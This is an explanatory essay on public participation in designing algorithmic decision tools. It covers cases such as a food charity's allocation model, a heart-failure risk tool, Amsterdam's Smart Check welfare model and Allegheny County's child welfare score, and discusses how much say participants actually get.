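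The comparison probably overstates the algorithm's advantage, because it used only historical data. The researchers excluded recipients that were closed or did not take that type of food, but a dispatcher may also have sent food further away because a nearer pantry had turned it down that morning. The test also did not measure how much the participants contributed. Dispatchers tended to remember the organisations they had used recently, and any program that considered all 380 recipients would have corrected some of that. A fairer test would have included an algorithm that developers had written without consulting anyone. Lee and colleagues planned to deploy their algorithm in the field next, but the performance results in Procaccia's 2026 lecture still come from historical data.

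The models were also useful before anyone combined them. Staff had assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives, but the volunteers' models varied widely, and one employee began to wonder whether she had been listening mainly to those who complained. Eight participants came to think better of the charity. It seems reasonable that one volunteer trusted it less after learning that its staff gave little weight to food access, income and poverty, which mattered most to her.

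### When people dislike every option

Robertson and Salehi's main objection in *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (2020) is that a participant may want something that isn't among the options. The voter from the recipient organisation might think that the pantry, the shelter and the club all have more vegetables than they can store, and that the charity should buy them refrigerators. The program would still record a first choice for the club.

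Their case is San Francisco, where from 2011 families ranked the city's public schools and an algorithm assigned children so as to satisfy as many of the rankings as it could. The school district had hoped for more diverse classrooms and fairer access to good schools. By 2018 its board had voted to replace the system, which had made segregation worse. Robertson and Salehi trace the failure to three assumptions:

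- **People have fixed preferences among the options.** Parents had 72 elementary schools to research and relied heavily on other parents' opinions. Better-off White parents tended to favour the same few schools.
- **The preferences contain everything that matters.** A parent without a car may rank a weak local school first because there is no bus to a better one. A council of African American parents wanted good programmes in their own neighbourhoods, which no ranking of existing schools could express.
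- **Combining the preferences gives the best result for the group.** Schools would have stayed heavily segregated even if every child had got their first choice.

The comparison with the food charity is inexact because San Francisco's parents were asking for places for their own children, while most of the charity's participants were judging what would be fair to others. Robertson and Salehi, citing Lee and colleagues, accept that preferences can help build trust where people have fairly equal power. They also recommend asking people about a system's rules as well as its results, as Lee and colleagues did. But the objection about missing options applies in both cases, and would be stronger in child welfare. A parent who had to choose which of two families to investigate could not answer that the agency should score neither, though refusal was a common answer when researchers asked parents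 open questions.

The list of options can even affect which one wins. In the example with equal votes, the shelter beat the pantry by a point. Without the club on the list, they would have tied, with two voters preferring each. Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023), in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, point out that technical experts often draw up the options before anyone votes. They cite critics who call it "pseudo-participation" when people can only select or evaluate choices that others have defined.

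In *From Preference Elicitation to Participatory ML*, Feffer, Skirpan and colleagues (2023) likewise question whether collecting structured preferences counts as participatory design. Their critical survey compares existing methods and proposes ten axes for evaluating how non-technical people take part. A project can do well on one axis and badly on another. The food charity's participants, for instance, directly controlled the weights but had little control over the list of factors.

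A minority can also lose influence when a program combines people's models. In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) analysed other researchers' proposal that self-driving cars use the average of everyone's weights. They modelled a population of two groups, each united in its views. In this model, a 30% minority wins about 26% of the disputed cases if it disagrees with the majority on half of all pairs, but only about 13% if it disagrees on five pairs in six. The minority therefore loses more of its influence as the disagreement grows, even if everyone answers honestly.

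A Borda count works differently, so these figures do not apply to the food charity. But with only two options it is an ordinary majority vote, and a united minority would lose every time. Lee and colleagues think it virtually impossible for participants to gain by giving false answers, because each model affects so many unpredictable decisions. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton are less confident that a Borda count solves this problem. Picking a voter at random for each decision and following that person's preference does remove the incentive to lie. A 30% minority would then win 30% of disputes on average, but few families would accept a lottery to choose whose opinion decides their case. The three researchers would prefer that disadvantaged groups have a real say and deliberate with the others.

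Organisers could partly answer the objection by adding "neither" to every pair and asking for a reason. They would have to agree beforehand what to do if many people choose it, since discarding those answers would be no better than never offering the option. Procaccia suggests a more ambitious remedy, generative social choice, in which a language model reads participants' survey answers and writes new proposals that a group of them should find satisfactory. The model could in principle propose the refrigerators. It would also have to predict how satisfied each person would be, so organisers would need to check the proposals with participants.

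### Eleven patients redesign a heart tool

A pilot with heart failure patients gave participants much more control over a tool's purpose than over its numbers. *Strategic Patient Involvement in Medical AI Co-Design* (Arbelaez Ossa, Boonstra and colleagues, 2026) describes the pilot, which was part of a European project on a model that predicts cardiovascular risk. Such a model could help doctors decide whether an emergency patient can safely go home.

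Eleven patients took an online course and attended a webinar on AI, then met in person for five sessions over two days. The sessions followed the design stage of FUTURE-AI, a guideline for trustworthy medical AI. In the last exercise, the patients designed their ideal tool. At first they expected to react to something that already existed, as patients usually do, but they became more ambitious once they felt free to design.

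Working in two separate groups, they produced similar designs. The right-hand column adds questions that a developer would still have to answer.

| What the patients specified | What a developer would still need to know |
|---|---|
| A tool for patients, where the project had planned one for clinicians | Who is with the patient when the result is bad? |
| Information about the whole person as well as acute clinical measurements | Which of these facts do hospitals record? |
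| Risk in words, with clear next steps, in place of a number | At what probability does a risk become "high"? |
| No prediction when the model cannot make a reliable one | How unreliable is too unreliable? |
| Explanations in layers that the patient controls | What does everyone see first? |

The patients also built in emotional safeguards because the prediction concerned their own risk of death. A developer could easily display that prediction like any other output. The groups' agreement is encouraging, but both had taken the same course and worked through sessions based on the same guideline, which may have suggested some of the answers.

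The demand that the tool show no prediction when it would be unreliable is valuable, because most software shows a result whenever it has enough data to calculate one. But suppose 150 of 1,000 emergency patients have an unusual combination of illnesses. Withholding their predictions would make the tool more reliable for the other 850, but the 150 would get no help from it, and they may also be the hardest cases for their doctors. Patients could reasonably disagree about when the tool should withhold a prediction.

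As of August 2026, these designs had not become part of a working tool. Arbelaez Ossa and colleagues write that the designs "will now feed back into our project", and the patients warned that funding and rules often stop such ideas from reaching the final product. Even so, the pilot went well beyond the usual consultation. The European Society of Cardiology describes one such consultation in another heart failure project, where patients and clinicians at five sites commented on a first version of a risk prediction tool, particularly its visual design. The food charity's participants set the weights in a tool whose purpose was already settled, while the heart patients changed the purpose but still depend on developers for all the tool's internal workings.

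### What a vote cannot settle

Participants could set the weights in the food charity's models because those weights express values. In a predictive risk model, the weights are estimates of fact. A group of parents cannot decide by vote how much a jail booking raises the chance that a court will remove a child, because that depends on what courts have done. They can still decide questions of value, such as whether the model should use jail bookings at all and where to set the cut-off.

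Missing data limit what even a value-based model can take into account. People interviewed before the food study thought it important how fast an organisation could hand out food, but speed is not among the algorithm's eight factors. The heart patients' wish for whole-person information may be hard to meet for the same reason. If hospitals have not recorded whether past patients had somebody at home to look after them, developers cannot learn how much this matters. Participants can ask the hospital to start recording it, but developers would have to wait for enough cases, and some patients may not want the hospital to know.

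Participants also cannot make a model more accurate simply by requiring accuracy. They could ask that Allegheny's child welfare model rank 95% of pairs correctly, instead of 76%, but the county's records would be no more informative. The requirement could still be sensible if everyone understands that the likely result is no tool. A large number of factors can make it harder for participants to shape a model. Allegheny's has 126, while Lee and colleagues used only eight to ten that people could understand. They say that models with hundreds will need new techniques.

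Fairness measures can also conflict, so that no model satisfies all of them. Suppose the 1,000 invented hotline calls come equally from two districts, and removals are more common in the northern one.

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Calls | 500 | 500 |
| Removals | 70 | 30 |
| Marked high risk | 140 | 60 |
| Marked, with a removal | 42 | 18 |
| Marked, without a removal | 98 | 42 |
| Share of marked families with a removal | 30% | 30% |
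| Share of removals that the tool marked | 60% | 60% |
| Share of families without a removal that the tool marked | 23% | 9% |

Marked families are equally likely to lose a child in either district, and the tool catches the same share of removals in both. But among families that will not lose a child, those in the north are more than twice as likely to be marked as those in the south. Parents might well vote for equality on all three measures. No tool that wrongly marks some families can provide it as long as removals are more common in the north.

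### How to put a trade-off to a group

An analyst can still work out the effects of each compromise and let participants choose. Suppose a higher cut-off in the north would reduce the number of families marked without a removal from 98 to 38, or about 9%, the same as in the south. The number of removals the tool marks there would also fall, from 42 to 25. A facilitator can then ask whether sparing 60 families a mark is worth missing 17 more removals. This question is hard, but parents can answer it without knowing statistics. They may also want to know why removals are more common in the north, in case the figures reflect how officials treat families there.

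Simulations can show the effects of a rule in the same way. In 2014 Matt Kasman, a doctoral student at Stanford, simulated a proposal in San Francisco to give local children priority over children from areas with poor schools. The results suggested that the change would hold back progress towards fair access, and officials rejected the proposal. Robertson and Salehi use this as an example of how technical tools can inform a decision. But only the officials saw the simulations, and Robertson and Salehi argue that families should be able to guide such analyses too.

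The public can also help with choices made earlier in development. Simson, Draxler, Mehr and Kern (2025) used a citizen science website to gather people's views on the many decisions involved in building and evaluating a model, some of which trade fairness against privacy or performance. They used the answers to narrow the range of acceptable models. Under this approach, developers still do the technical work but can no longer pick whichever version scores best on the measure they prefer.

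Any prepared set of compromises has the weakness Robertson and Salehi identified, because somebody chose what to calculate. An organiser can reduce this weakness by holding two sessions. In the first, participants see two or three options and say what is missing, such as a lower cut-off with an offer of help in place of an investigation, or no score at all. Before the second session, the analyst works out the consequences of their suggestions and marks any they cannot assess from the data. To assess having no score, the analyst would need figures on how screeners decide without one. An agency can collect these only before it introduces the tool or by withholding the score from some staff.

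## How often does their input change what is built?

Options that participants add to a list matter only if someone can act on them. The 2023 survey of 80 research projects by Delgado and colleagues is the best overview of how often that is possible. Most project teams asked people for their views on limited parts of a system and kept the main decisions for themselves. The survey measures how much say participants were offered, not how much changed as a result. Input can have an effect even without a formal say, as when Allegheny County dropped a whole model partly because of doubts among staff who had no vote on it. A panel with a vote may still change very little if the options are nearly alike.

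### Eighty projects on one scale

Delgado and colleagues first built a scale from nine traditions of participation, including participatory design and deliberative democracy. Like Arnstein's ladder, it runs from little power to a lot, but it has only four levels:

- **Consult:** people state their preferences.
- **Include:** people discuss options that others have drawn up.
- **Collaborate:** people help to create the options.
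- **Own:** people shape the process as well as the outcome.

They then searched a large library of computing papers and the proceedings of leading AI conferences for projects that had used participatory methods to design an AI system. Two of the researchers read each paper and placed the project on the scale for each of the four questions in the table. A project could score high on one question and low on another, for example if its designers met the same tenants six times but discussed only the layout of a screen with them.

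| Question | What most projects did | What few projects did |
|---|---|---|
| Why did people take part? | To improve the experience of users (80 of 80) | To shape the system's scope and purpose (8) |
| What could they influence? | The user interface, including explanations of results (80) | The model's type, features, objective or cut-offs (8) |
| Who chose them? | The project's leaders (74) | Community groups with which the team had built a relationship (6) |
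| What form did it take? | Surveys, interviews, role play and other ways of collecting views (68) | More than one session with the same people (18) |

Three projects involved community members from start to finish, but none asked them early on how their participation should work or let them rule out AI.

The last finding is weaker than it looks because the survey included only papers that describe the design of an AI system. It would have missed any project that participants persuaded a team to abandon, since there would have been no system to describe. The count of eight projects that opened up the model is more informative, because the search didn't make such projects harder to find. But it still depends on what each team chose to report, and the survey drew on computing conferences, where an agency that quietly changed a tool after a public meeting would be unlikely to publish.

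### What happens after the paper

Many studies end before the tool is in regular use. The food charity's algorithm had been tested on old donations, the heart patients' designs were not yet part of a working product, and social workers tried the report-writing program for about an hour. Such studies can overstate or understate participants' influence. A feature added to a prototype at participants' request may disappear when the agency buys something cheaper, and a complaint that everyone ignored may resurface after a scandal and stop the project.

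A series of workshops in Britain stopped involving its participants even earlier. *Three Lessons from Citizen-Centric Participatory AI Design* (Schneiders, Kiden and colleagues, 2026) describes two sessions in which 14 members of the public built models of future AI agents from materials such as Lego and modelling clay. In a third session, 43 people from government, industry and other organisations judged which of the 14 models were feasible and when they might exist. Each session had new participants, so the people who invented the agents were not there to explain or defend them. Schneiders and colleagues acknowledge that some would have benefited from that discussion, and recommend keeping the same people throughout.

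Agencies do not usually track whether public input changes the tool either. *Emerging Practices in Participatory AI Design in Public Sector Innovation*, a conference workshop proposal by Saxena, Chambers and colleagues (2025), lists the usual measures of success: how many people came, how diverse they were and how much the public trusts the technology. All three can improve while the tool stays the same. Boston's guide for smart-city projects was instead used to record the changes officials made to project plans after hearing from the public. In general, though, Saxena and colleagues find limited evidence that participatory design leads to responsible AI.

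### Decisions made before the first session

Delgado and colleagues also interviewed 12 people who had worked on the surveyed projects. Most had wanted to give participants more power than they managed to. According to an earlier version of the research, from 2021, several interviewees from the public sector worked under laws that required a risk assessment tool, so they could ask people how to use it but not whether to use it.

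Employers and funders also limited participation. Company researchers had to fit their projects to performance targets set by senior management, and some had to include sponsors or other groups important to the business. Academics needed to publish quickly and had to fit the work into a semester or a grant. One interviewee admitted that "participatory" work often involved people for only two hours, but argued that this was better than nothing. All 12 interviewees had chosen to involve the public, so teams less interested in doing so probably leave even less open to participants' input.

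Some developers also hear little from participants directly. Many projects relied on design specialists to run the sessions and pass on the results, and one interviewee said of the participants, "I hardly got to talk to them at all". A specialist can explain a model clearly and without jargon, but can also lose the point of what participants say. For example, if a mother says that her six open cases show the agency's failures, and the specialist reports that she "wants more context", the developer may add a text box for context and believe that the problem is solved.

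Fear of publicity is another obstacle inside government. Judith Townend interviewed eight British civil servants and participation specialists about central government, focusing on justice and education, for Connected by Data's *Demand and delivery of public engagement on data and AI* (2026). They first completed a story about a hypothetical project, which let them speak more frankly than they might have about their own departments. Most described a culture in which officials fear the consequences of opening their work to the public and the media. They also said that senior leaders need to set aside money and time, and that the amounts reflect how much a department values engagement.

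Eight interviewees are too few to show how common these attitudes are, and as specialists in participation they have an interest in larger budgets for it. But their account is plausible, and it explains why a department might hold a workshop and then do nothing. A room and a facilitator are relatively cheap. Acting on what people say takes developers' time and a second round of testing, which a budget for "engagement" may not cover, as well as a manager willing to admit that the first plan was wrong. The interviewees did think the government's push for AI was an opportunity, because well-designed exercises on AI could make public engagement more normal elsewhere in the civil service.

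### The county that stopped asking

In the county where Kuo and colleagues studied homelessness services, service providers lost their yearly chance to suggest questions when the housing model replaced the questionnaire. The county held some forums and focus groups before the launch, but the people who remembered them heard nothing afterwards.

The county still held regular feedback sessions on its programmes and services, but these typically avoided anything that seemed too technical. Replacing a questionnaire with a model therefore removed the choice of who gets housing first from these existing discussions. One service provider suspected that this was deliberate, and said that the county reports feedback only against criteria it has set beforehand. A milder explanation is that people within the county doubted laypeople could comment usefully.

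This evidence comes from a few people's memories, and the county may have changed the model after the forums without telling them. If it did, it missed a good chance to show them that attending had been worthwhile. The forums were also poorly timed, because nobody had seen the model score a real person before the launch. Cases like that of the man who moved into a tent could hardly have come up. All the participants wanted regular opportunities to comment after the launch, when they would have had the most to say.

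### Products made somewhere else

Even a willing agency may be unable to change a tool it has bought. Most agencies cannot build AI systems themselves, as Saxena and colleagues point out, so they buy them from private companies. A supplier with many customers has little reason to remove a variable because parents in one county object to it, unless the contract requires it to. Public involvement therefore has to begin before the contract is signed, while the agency can still demand workshops, access to the model's details and changes at the supplier's expense.

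Under its procurement strategy, Amsterdam asks suppliers to show how they will involve residents throughout a project. In 2025 the city was still working out how to judge their answers. Connected by Data's *Annual Report 2025–26* describes work with the organisation ParticipationAI on principles for public participation in AI procurement. Such rules could give participants real influence, but if a clause is vague, a supplier can satisfy it with a single meeting.

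General-purpose models, such as the language models that draft case notes, are harder still to influence. A company trains one model for millions of users, and an agency then adapts it to a particular job. Delgado and colleagues observe that huge numbers of people already "participate" in such systems by producing writing or ratings that help train them, but have no say in what the systems are for. Workshops can help settle narrow matters, such as how to measure performance, but it is unclear how they could influence what data a company collects or what a large model is meant to do.

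The Southeast Asian social workers who tested a report-writing program could ask for another type of report or a warning on the screen, but the underlying model came from an American company that had not built it for social work. When the model left the violence out of a family's case, the researchers could change the instructions or add a check, but they could not find out why it had happened, and the company's next version might behave differently.

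Participants in a local workshop can still decide which tasks the model may do, which files it may read, who has to check the result and whether the agency should use it at all. A parent will probably care more about whether a language model may recommend an investigation than about what the company trained it on. The risk is that an agency will treat the model as fixed and invite comments only on its interface, as most of the 80 surveyed projects did with much smaller systems.

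### Amsterdam's Smart Check

The city of Amsterdam built its own model to screen applications for welfare benefits, consulted a standing council that included benefit recipients, and tested the model for bias. MIT Technology Review, the non-profit newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw later investigated the project together, with the city's cooperation. Their story is the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

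When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and may pass the application to an investigator. Investigators can demand bank records, summon the applicant or visit the home unannounced, and payments may be delayed in the meantime. Investigators find nothing wrong in more than half of these cases. In 2019 the city began developing Smart Check to take over the first screening. It hoped to investigate fewer people, catch more errors, save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from repaying debts.

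The model was trained on 3,400 past investigations. The final version used 15 facts about an applicant, such as earlier benefits, assets and the number of registered addresses, to calculate a risk score. The city chose a type of model that shows how each fact affects the score, and left out gender, nationality and age. Applications scoring above 0.56 went to an investigator.

City staff presented the plan to the Participation Council in the autumn of 2021. This body had up to 15 members, including benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups, and could give the city formal advice. After two more meetings it advised the city in March 2022 to stop. According to the city's account on Open Research Amsterdam, the council had three main concerns:

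- **Discrimination:** the model at that stage used year of birth, and the council considered it discriminatory to treat age as a sign of fraud.
- **Proportionality:** the city would process personal data about every applicant to find a small number of irregularities.
- **Democratic control:** the city was using algorithms on residents' data without enough openness or oversight.

The second objection was that a city should not compute a suspicion score for people who have only asked for help. The council put the share of fraudulent applications at about 3%, so for every 1,000 applicants, the model would score about 970 honest people to find 30 dishonest ones. The city replied, in effect, that caseworkers already screened everybody and that a better model would lead to fewer needless investigations. That is a reasonable answer if the model works, which the council could not know in 2022, but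 it does not address the objection to scoring honest applicants in the first place.

The city removed age and some other variables and carried on. Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the pilot, thought the council would never have approved because there was "too much emotion" in the group. Anke van der Vliet, a member who had campaigned for welfare recipients since the 1970s, said they had distrusted the project from the start. The members had also wanted the city to deal with other problems, such as benefits that lag behind the cost of living and the need to document every change in circumstances.

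### A bias that changed direction

The city tested the first version on recent applications and had staff check those it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model turned out to be biased against people without Dutch nationality. The figures in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* show that the size of the bias depends on the measure used.

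| First version of the model | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants in the group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city chose the measure in the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. On that measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged. But the third row is the relevant one for someone whose application was in order, and there the difference was 70%. In the last row, Dutch applicants fare worse. (All these rates are far higher than in daily practice, where caseworkers flagged around 7% of people.) Choosing between these measures is a value judgment that benefit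 recipients could have discussed without training in statistics. Neither the city nor the journalists mention any role for the Participation Council in the choice.

The developers then changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that had deserved investigation, they gave less weight to people with a non-Western nationality and more to people with a Western one. They did the reverse among cases that had not deserved investigation. The two groups' shares of wrong flags became almost equal. Full-time parents fared worse than before compared with other applicants, and the gap in the last row of the table widened. The city's tests also suggested the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers, and the team went ahead with a pilot on real applications in the spring and summer of 2023.

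The model processed nearly 1,600 applications. The journalists found that it led to more investigations instead of fewer, and was hardly better than caseworkers at picking out the right applications. It now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than others, the opposite of the first test. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the cut-off was too low, which the city could easily have corrected, but the reversal of the bias is harder to explain.

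Chance may explain part of the 22% gap between women and men. Suppose that half of the 1,600 applicants were women and that the model wrongly flagged one applicant in ten. The gap would then mean about 88 women and 72 men wrongly flagged, a difference that could arise by chance. This does not show that the model was fair, but it fits the city's conclusion that it could not tell whether the model discriminated. The city disagrees with the journalists about accuracy, reporting that the model appeared to do better than the old method, with fewer false alarms. The journalists' figures came from tests that the city ran for them on its own data, and some of the city's repeated analyses did not match its earlier ones, so an outsider cannot fully settle the disagreement.

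### Did the objections stop it, or the results?

In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the pilot. The order of events helps separate the Participation Council's influence from that of the tests.

| Date | Event | What the city did next |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | The Participation Council advises the city to stop | Removed some variables and continued |
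| May 2022 | The first test finds bias | Changed the training data and continued |
| Spring and summer 2023 | The pilot runs | Evaluated the results |
| Early November 2023 | Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate advising the city, recommends stopping | Ended the pilot later that month |
| April 2024 | The elected city council discusses the decision | Confirmed it |

The Participation Council clearly changed the contents of the Smart Check model, whereas participants in 72 of the 80 projects surveyed by Delgado and colleagues had no input into the model itself. But the city did not follow the council's main advice, and worked on the model for another 20 months after receiving it. De Koning said of the improved test results, "Because it was fair … we could continue the process." If the pilot had gone well, the city would very probably have kept the model despite the council's objection.

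The results alone did not decide the matter. The team wanted about another year to improve the model, which might have performed better with a higher cut-off. Groot Wassink refused because the city could not rule out discrimination, and later said that other parties would rightly have criticised him for continuing. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* also mentions growing political pressure. In a recent scandal, the Dutch government, aided by an algorithm, had wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, and the whole cabinet had resigned. The Participation Council's warning may have added to the pressure by putting the risk of discrimination on record before the first test. De Zwart's advice came weeks before the decision and may have mattered more. No document shows how much weight the alderman gave to either.

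The city gives the Participation Council more credit in its own account, saying that the elected council's concerns matched those of the Participation Council and led to the end of the project. The concerns did overlap, but that is not evidence that one body persuaded the other. Elected members heard about the project only in March 2023, the month the pilot was due to start. One of them, Elisabeth IJmker, felt that the city was informing them rather than asking for a vote.

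Stopping the model did not give the Participation Council what it wanted either. The city went back to screening by caseworkers, which its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Van der Vliet said recipients had always known that the existing system was discriminatory. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, called the return to caseworker screening "a bit like no decision". The city promised a report on bias in the caseworkers' process but has postponed it several times. The project had cost an estimated €535,000, and IJmker wondered whether the money would have been better spent on more staff for personal contact with residents.

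The city abolished the Participation Council in January 2024 because an evaluation had found that the arrangement was not working properly, according to Gemeente Amsterdam's *intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2024). The decision does not mention Smart Check. A successor now advises the city on the same law. The city aims to give at least six of its twelve seats to benefit recipients or organisations that represent them, according to Gemeente Amsterdam's *wijziging van de Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025).

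### The charge of participation-washing

Critics argue that this kind of consultation can do more for the organiser than for the people consulted. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), whose work Delgado and colleagues summarise, distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice, and warn that people's contributions may be tokenistic or extractive. Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022) add that people can be included without participating, since someone can belong to a group and never vote, write or act. On this view, a weak workshop may be worse than none because it takes people's time, gives the tool a better reputation than it deserves, and lets the agency refuse a public hearing by saying it has already consulted people.

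Defenders of limited consultation reply that it still finds mistakes. The Participation Council in Amsterdam questioned the use of age, and homeless people in the United States explained why emergency visits are a poor sign of need, though neither group had any power over the final decision. Organisers who waited for an agency to hand over control might wait for ever, and the agency would meanwhile build the tool without hearing about these faults. Delgado and colleagues take a position in between. They do not think every project has to give participants ownership, but they reject the idea that some participation is always better than none, and they want organisers to state at the start how much weight participants' views will carry.

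Both sides can be right about different workshops, and an agency could collect evidence to show which side is right about its own. Before the first session, it could give an outside body a dated list of the changes it already plans to make. If participants then make 40 suggestions and the agency announces that it has adopted 12, but nine of those were already on the list, the workshop produced at most three changes. The outside body could also check whether those three concern the screen or the model's purpose, whether participants received reasons for the 28 rejections, and whether the changes are still in place a year after launch. Making no changes is not participation-washing if the agency has good reasons, but advertising the workshop after making none probably is.

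Publicity is the easiest part to check, and Amsterdam's record is mixed. The city's page about the project says that the Participation Council wanted the project to stop. In a list of examples of citizen participation, Open Research Amsterdam says only that the council provided "valuable input on the design and use of this algorithm". The city's *Researchworthiness* entry in the national Algorithm Register lists the formal assessments the model went through but not the council's advice. The entry marks Smart Check as out of use but still includes claims from before the pilot that the model treats groups more equally than caseworkers do and judges applications better.

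## What would give participants the power to change or stop a tool?

Amsterdam's Participation Council could not stop Smart Check, because the city was free to reject its advice. Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, argue that participation usually stays this weak because of how agencies document it. An agency has its report headings and meeting counts ready before anyone speaks. A request for a clearer screen fits under one of the headings, but "Do not build this" or "you are treating poverty as abuse" does not, so the official record omits the comments that would have restricted the agency most. Pandey and Saxena call this the legibility trap, drawing on the political scientist James Scott's account of how states simplify social life into categories they can administer.

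If they are right, better facilitation will not help much, and participants need power from outside the agency. They give fairly good evidence that outside power matters, but less convincing evidence that record-keeping is what keeps participants weak.

### How to read a record for what is missing

Pandey and Saxena collected 22 documents on three American cases: eight on Allegheny County's child welfare tool, seven on facial recognition by the Detroit police, and seven on the rules for buying surveillance technology in Oakland, California. The documents include contracts, policies, evaluations, minutes and local laws. Only the Allegheny case concerns a predictive risk model.

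The two researchers used critical discourse analysis, which treats the wording of a text as evidence of who holds power. Each coded all the documents under five categories. They demonstrated the method on a passage in which Allegheny County calls community engagement "a priority" and counts six meetings about the project.

| Category | What the researchers look for | Result for this passage |
|---|---|---|
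| Voice representation | Whose words appear, and in what form | The county's; no family appears |
| Input language | Terms for what people contributed | "Priority" and a number of meetings |
| Decision language | Reasons for the agency's choices | None here; elsewhere, mainly accuracy |
| Structural position | Where the public's views come in the document | Prominent |
| Absence markers | Things people said elsewhere that are missing | Everything that people said at the meetings |

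This is a good way to find out what an outsider could learn from the official record, but it cannot establish what happened at the meetings. A developer might have changed the model after a meeting without anyone writing down why.

### Who came to Allegheny County's meetings?

According to Pandey and Saxena, families do not appear as participants in any of the 22 documents, and the county let professionals stand in for the community. They support this with a list of service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. The list comes from a 2018 evaluation of how the county introduced the tool, but it describes the people the evaluators interviewed. Another passage of the evaluation, reprinted in Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019), lists "consumer groups" among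 the audience at the community meetings. In American human services, consumers are usually the people who use a service, so some parents may well have attended. The evaluators do not report who they were or what they said.

Pandey and Saxena also say the meetings were about who owns the data. The evaluators mention another topic, whether the tool might preserve or worsen racial and socioeconomic disparities. That is close to the objection the county supposedly had no category for. The presenters replied that the tool would ideally make decisions more consistent and leave less room for screeners' biases. The county eventually left race out of the model, partly because including it had not made the model significantly more accurate. An objection about how the system treats poor and Black families had become a question about one variable, which supports the idea of a legibility trap better than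 the examples Pandey and Saxena chose.

Pandey and Saxena also stop quoting the county too early. In the next lines of its *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019), the Allegheny County Department of Human Services reports three open meetings to which it invited more than 30 groups, including the courts and the American Civil Liberties Union, which often sues governments. It adds that feedback "influenced the project throughout its development". Pandey and Saxena should have mentioned the meetings, because inviting likely critics to an open meeting is quite different from briefing funders in private. But the county gives no example of anything that changed as a result, which is the same fault they criticize.

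The evaluators' claim that stakeholders "overwhelmingly applauded" the county's openness also rests on very few people. After the launch they interviewed a dozen people. At least eight were county staff, and one of the others worked for a foundation that the county had approached for money. An outsider also remarked that the presentation had not changed in two years. If two years of feedback did not change the slides, the meetings were probably meant to inform people. At least one call screener similarly complained that they should have had a chance to contribute to the design.

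The county was willing to talk to families about a later predictive tool, Hello Baby, which uses data to identify families and offer them help. *Community Engagement* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2020) describes discussions from 2017 with families, peer support professionals, child welfare workers and service providers about whether they were comfortable with this use of data. The county also claims that "all input was incorporated". Either nobody told it to drop the idea, or it counted that input as incorporated without following it.

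A 2024 research summary from the Allegheny County Department of Human Services is a clearer case of a demand being recorded correctly but then treated as a misunderstanding of the facts. The summary lists what participants wanted in workshops held by Stapleton and colleagues, including money for families instead of models and a larger role for families in decisions about such tools. The department comments that the responses reflected concerns that "did not appear justified", and fairly points out that participants had not seen the evidence that the tool narrowed racial gaps. That evidence could correct a parent's belief that the tool widens those gaps, but it doesn't show that the parent is wrong to want a say.

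### A lost vote in Detroit

The Detroit police began using facial recognition in 2017 with Project Green Light, a network of cameras at local businesses. They signed the contract without public input or city council approval, according to Pandey and Saxena. Civil rights groups organised against the contract, which came before the council for renewal on September 29, 2020. Activist Tawana Petty told the council that the city was using racially biased technology on Black residents while mostly white cities were banning it. Council member James Tate replied in effect that victims of crime wanted every tool available, and the council extended the contract.

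Pandey and Saxena argue that Petty was describing a racial injustice, and that the council turned her statement into one preference to weigh against others. This is a plausible reading of the two quotations, but their source for the debate is a short news story from WDET, a local radio station, which cannot establish what the council failed to discuss. The opposition is also on the record, since the opponents spoke and reporters quoted them. They lost a vote among elected officials who also had other constituents to consider, and fuller minutes would not have changed that result.

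In 2021 the campaign won a local law that requires a public hearing and a council vote before the city uses new surveillance technology. The law makes an exception for "exigent circumstances". Petty objected that the police would define these circumstances themselves, that the council would approve them in closed session, and that repeated extensions could make the rule ineffective. A city needs some exception for emergencies, but a safer one would define an emergency in the law and end automatically after, say, 30 days.

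Petty said that years of campaigning had left her "beyond exhausted". Pandey and Saxena regard this as a harm separate from any that the cameras do. Drawing on the philosopher Kelly Oliver, they argue that people who speak repeatedly without getting a real answer lose some of their capacity to act politically. One activist's remark is weak evidence for such a broad claim, but it does suggest that consultation can harm participants in a way that no agency measures.

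### Oakland's commission can advise, and the council must listen

Oakland created its Privacy Advisory Commission in January 2016, after residents organised against a surveillance centre at the city's port. A later law, amended in 2021, requires the city to get the city council's approval before acquiring any surveillance technology. The council must first consider the commission's recommendation, and may approve the technology only if it finds that the benefits to the community outweigh the costs and that civil liberties and civil rights will be protected.

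Pandey and Saxena identify four conditions that gave participation more force in Oakland than in the other two places. The right-hand column shows, with invented examples, how a county could apply each condition to a child welfare score.

| Condition | Oakland's version | A version for a child welfare score |
|---|---|---|
| A power to refuse, set in law beforehand | The city council must vote before a purchase | The elected county council must vote before the department signs a contract |
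| An independent body | The commission is outside the police department | Parents and former foster children sit on a commission outside the child welfare department |
| Burden of proof on the agency | The council must find that benefits outweigh costs | The department must show that screeners decide better with the score |
| Yearly review | The city reports on its use of surveillance every year | Permission to use the score lapses if no report arrives |

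Pandey and Saxena call the first condition a "binding no". The council has that power over the police, but the commissioners can only make recommendations. If they recommend against a technology, the council can still buy it after making the required findings. Oakland's law therefore requires politicians to listen before they decide, which is more than Allegheny's parents had, but it does not give residents a veto.

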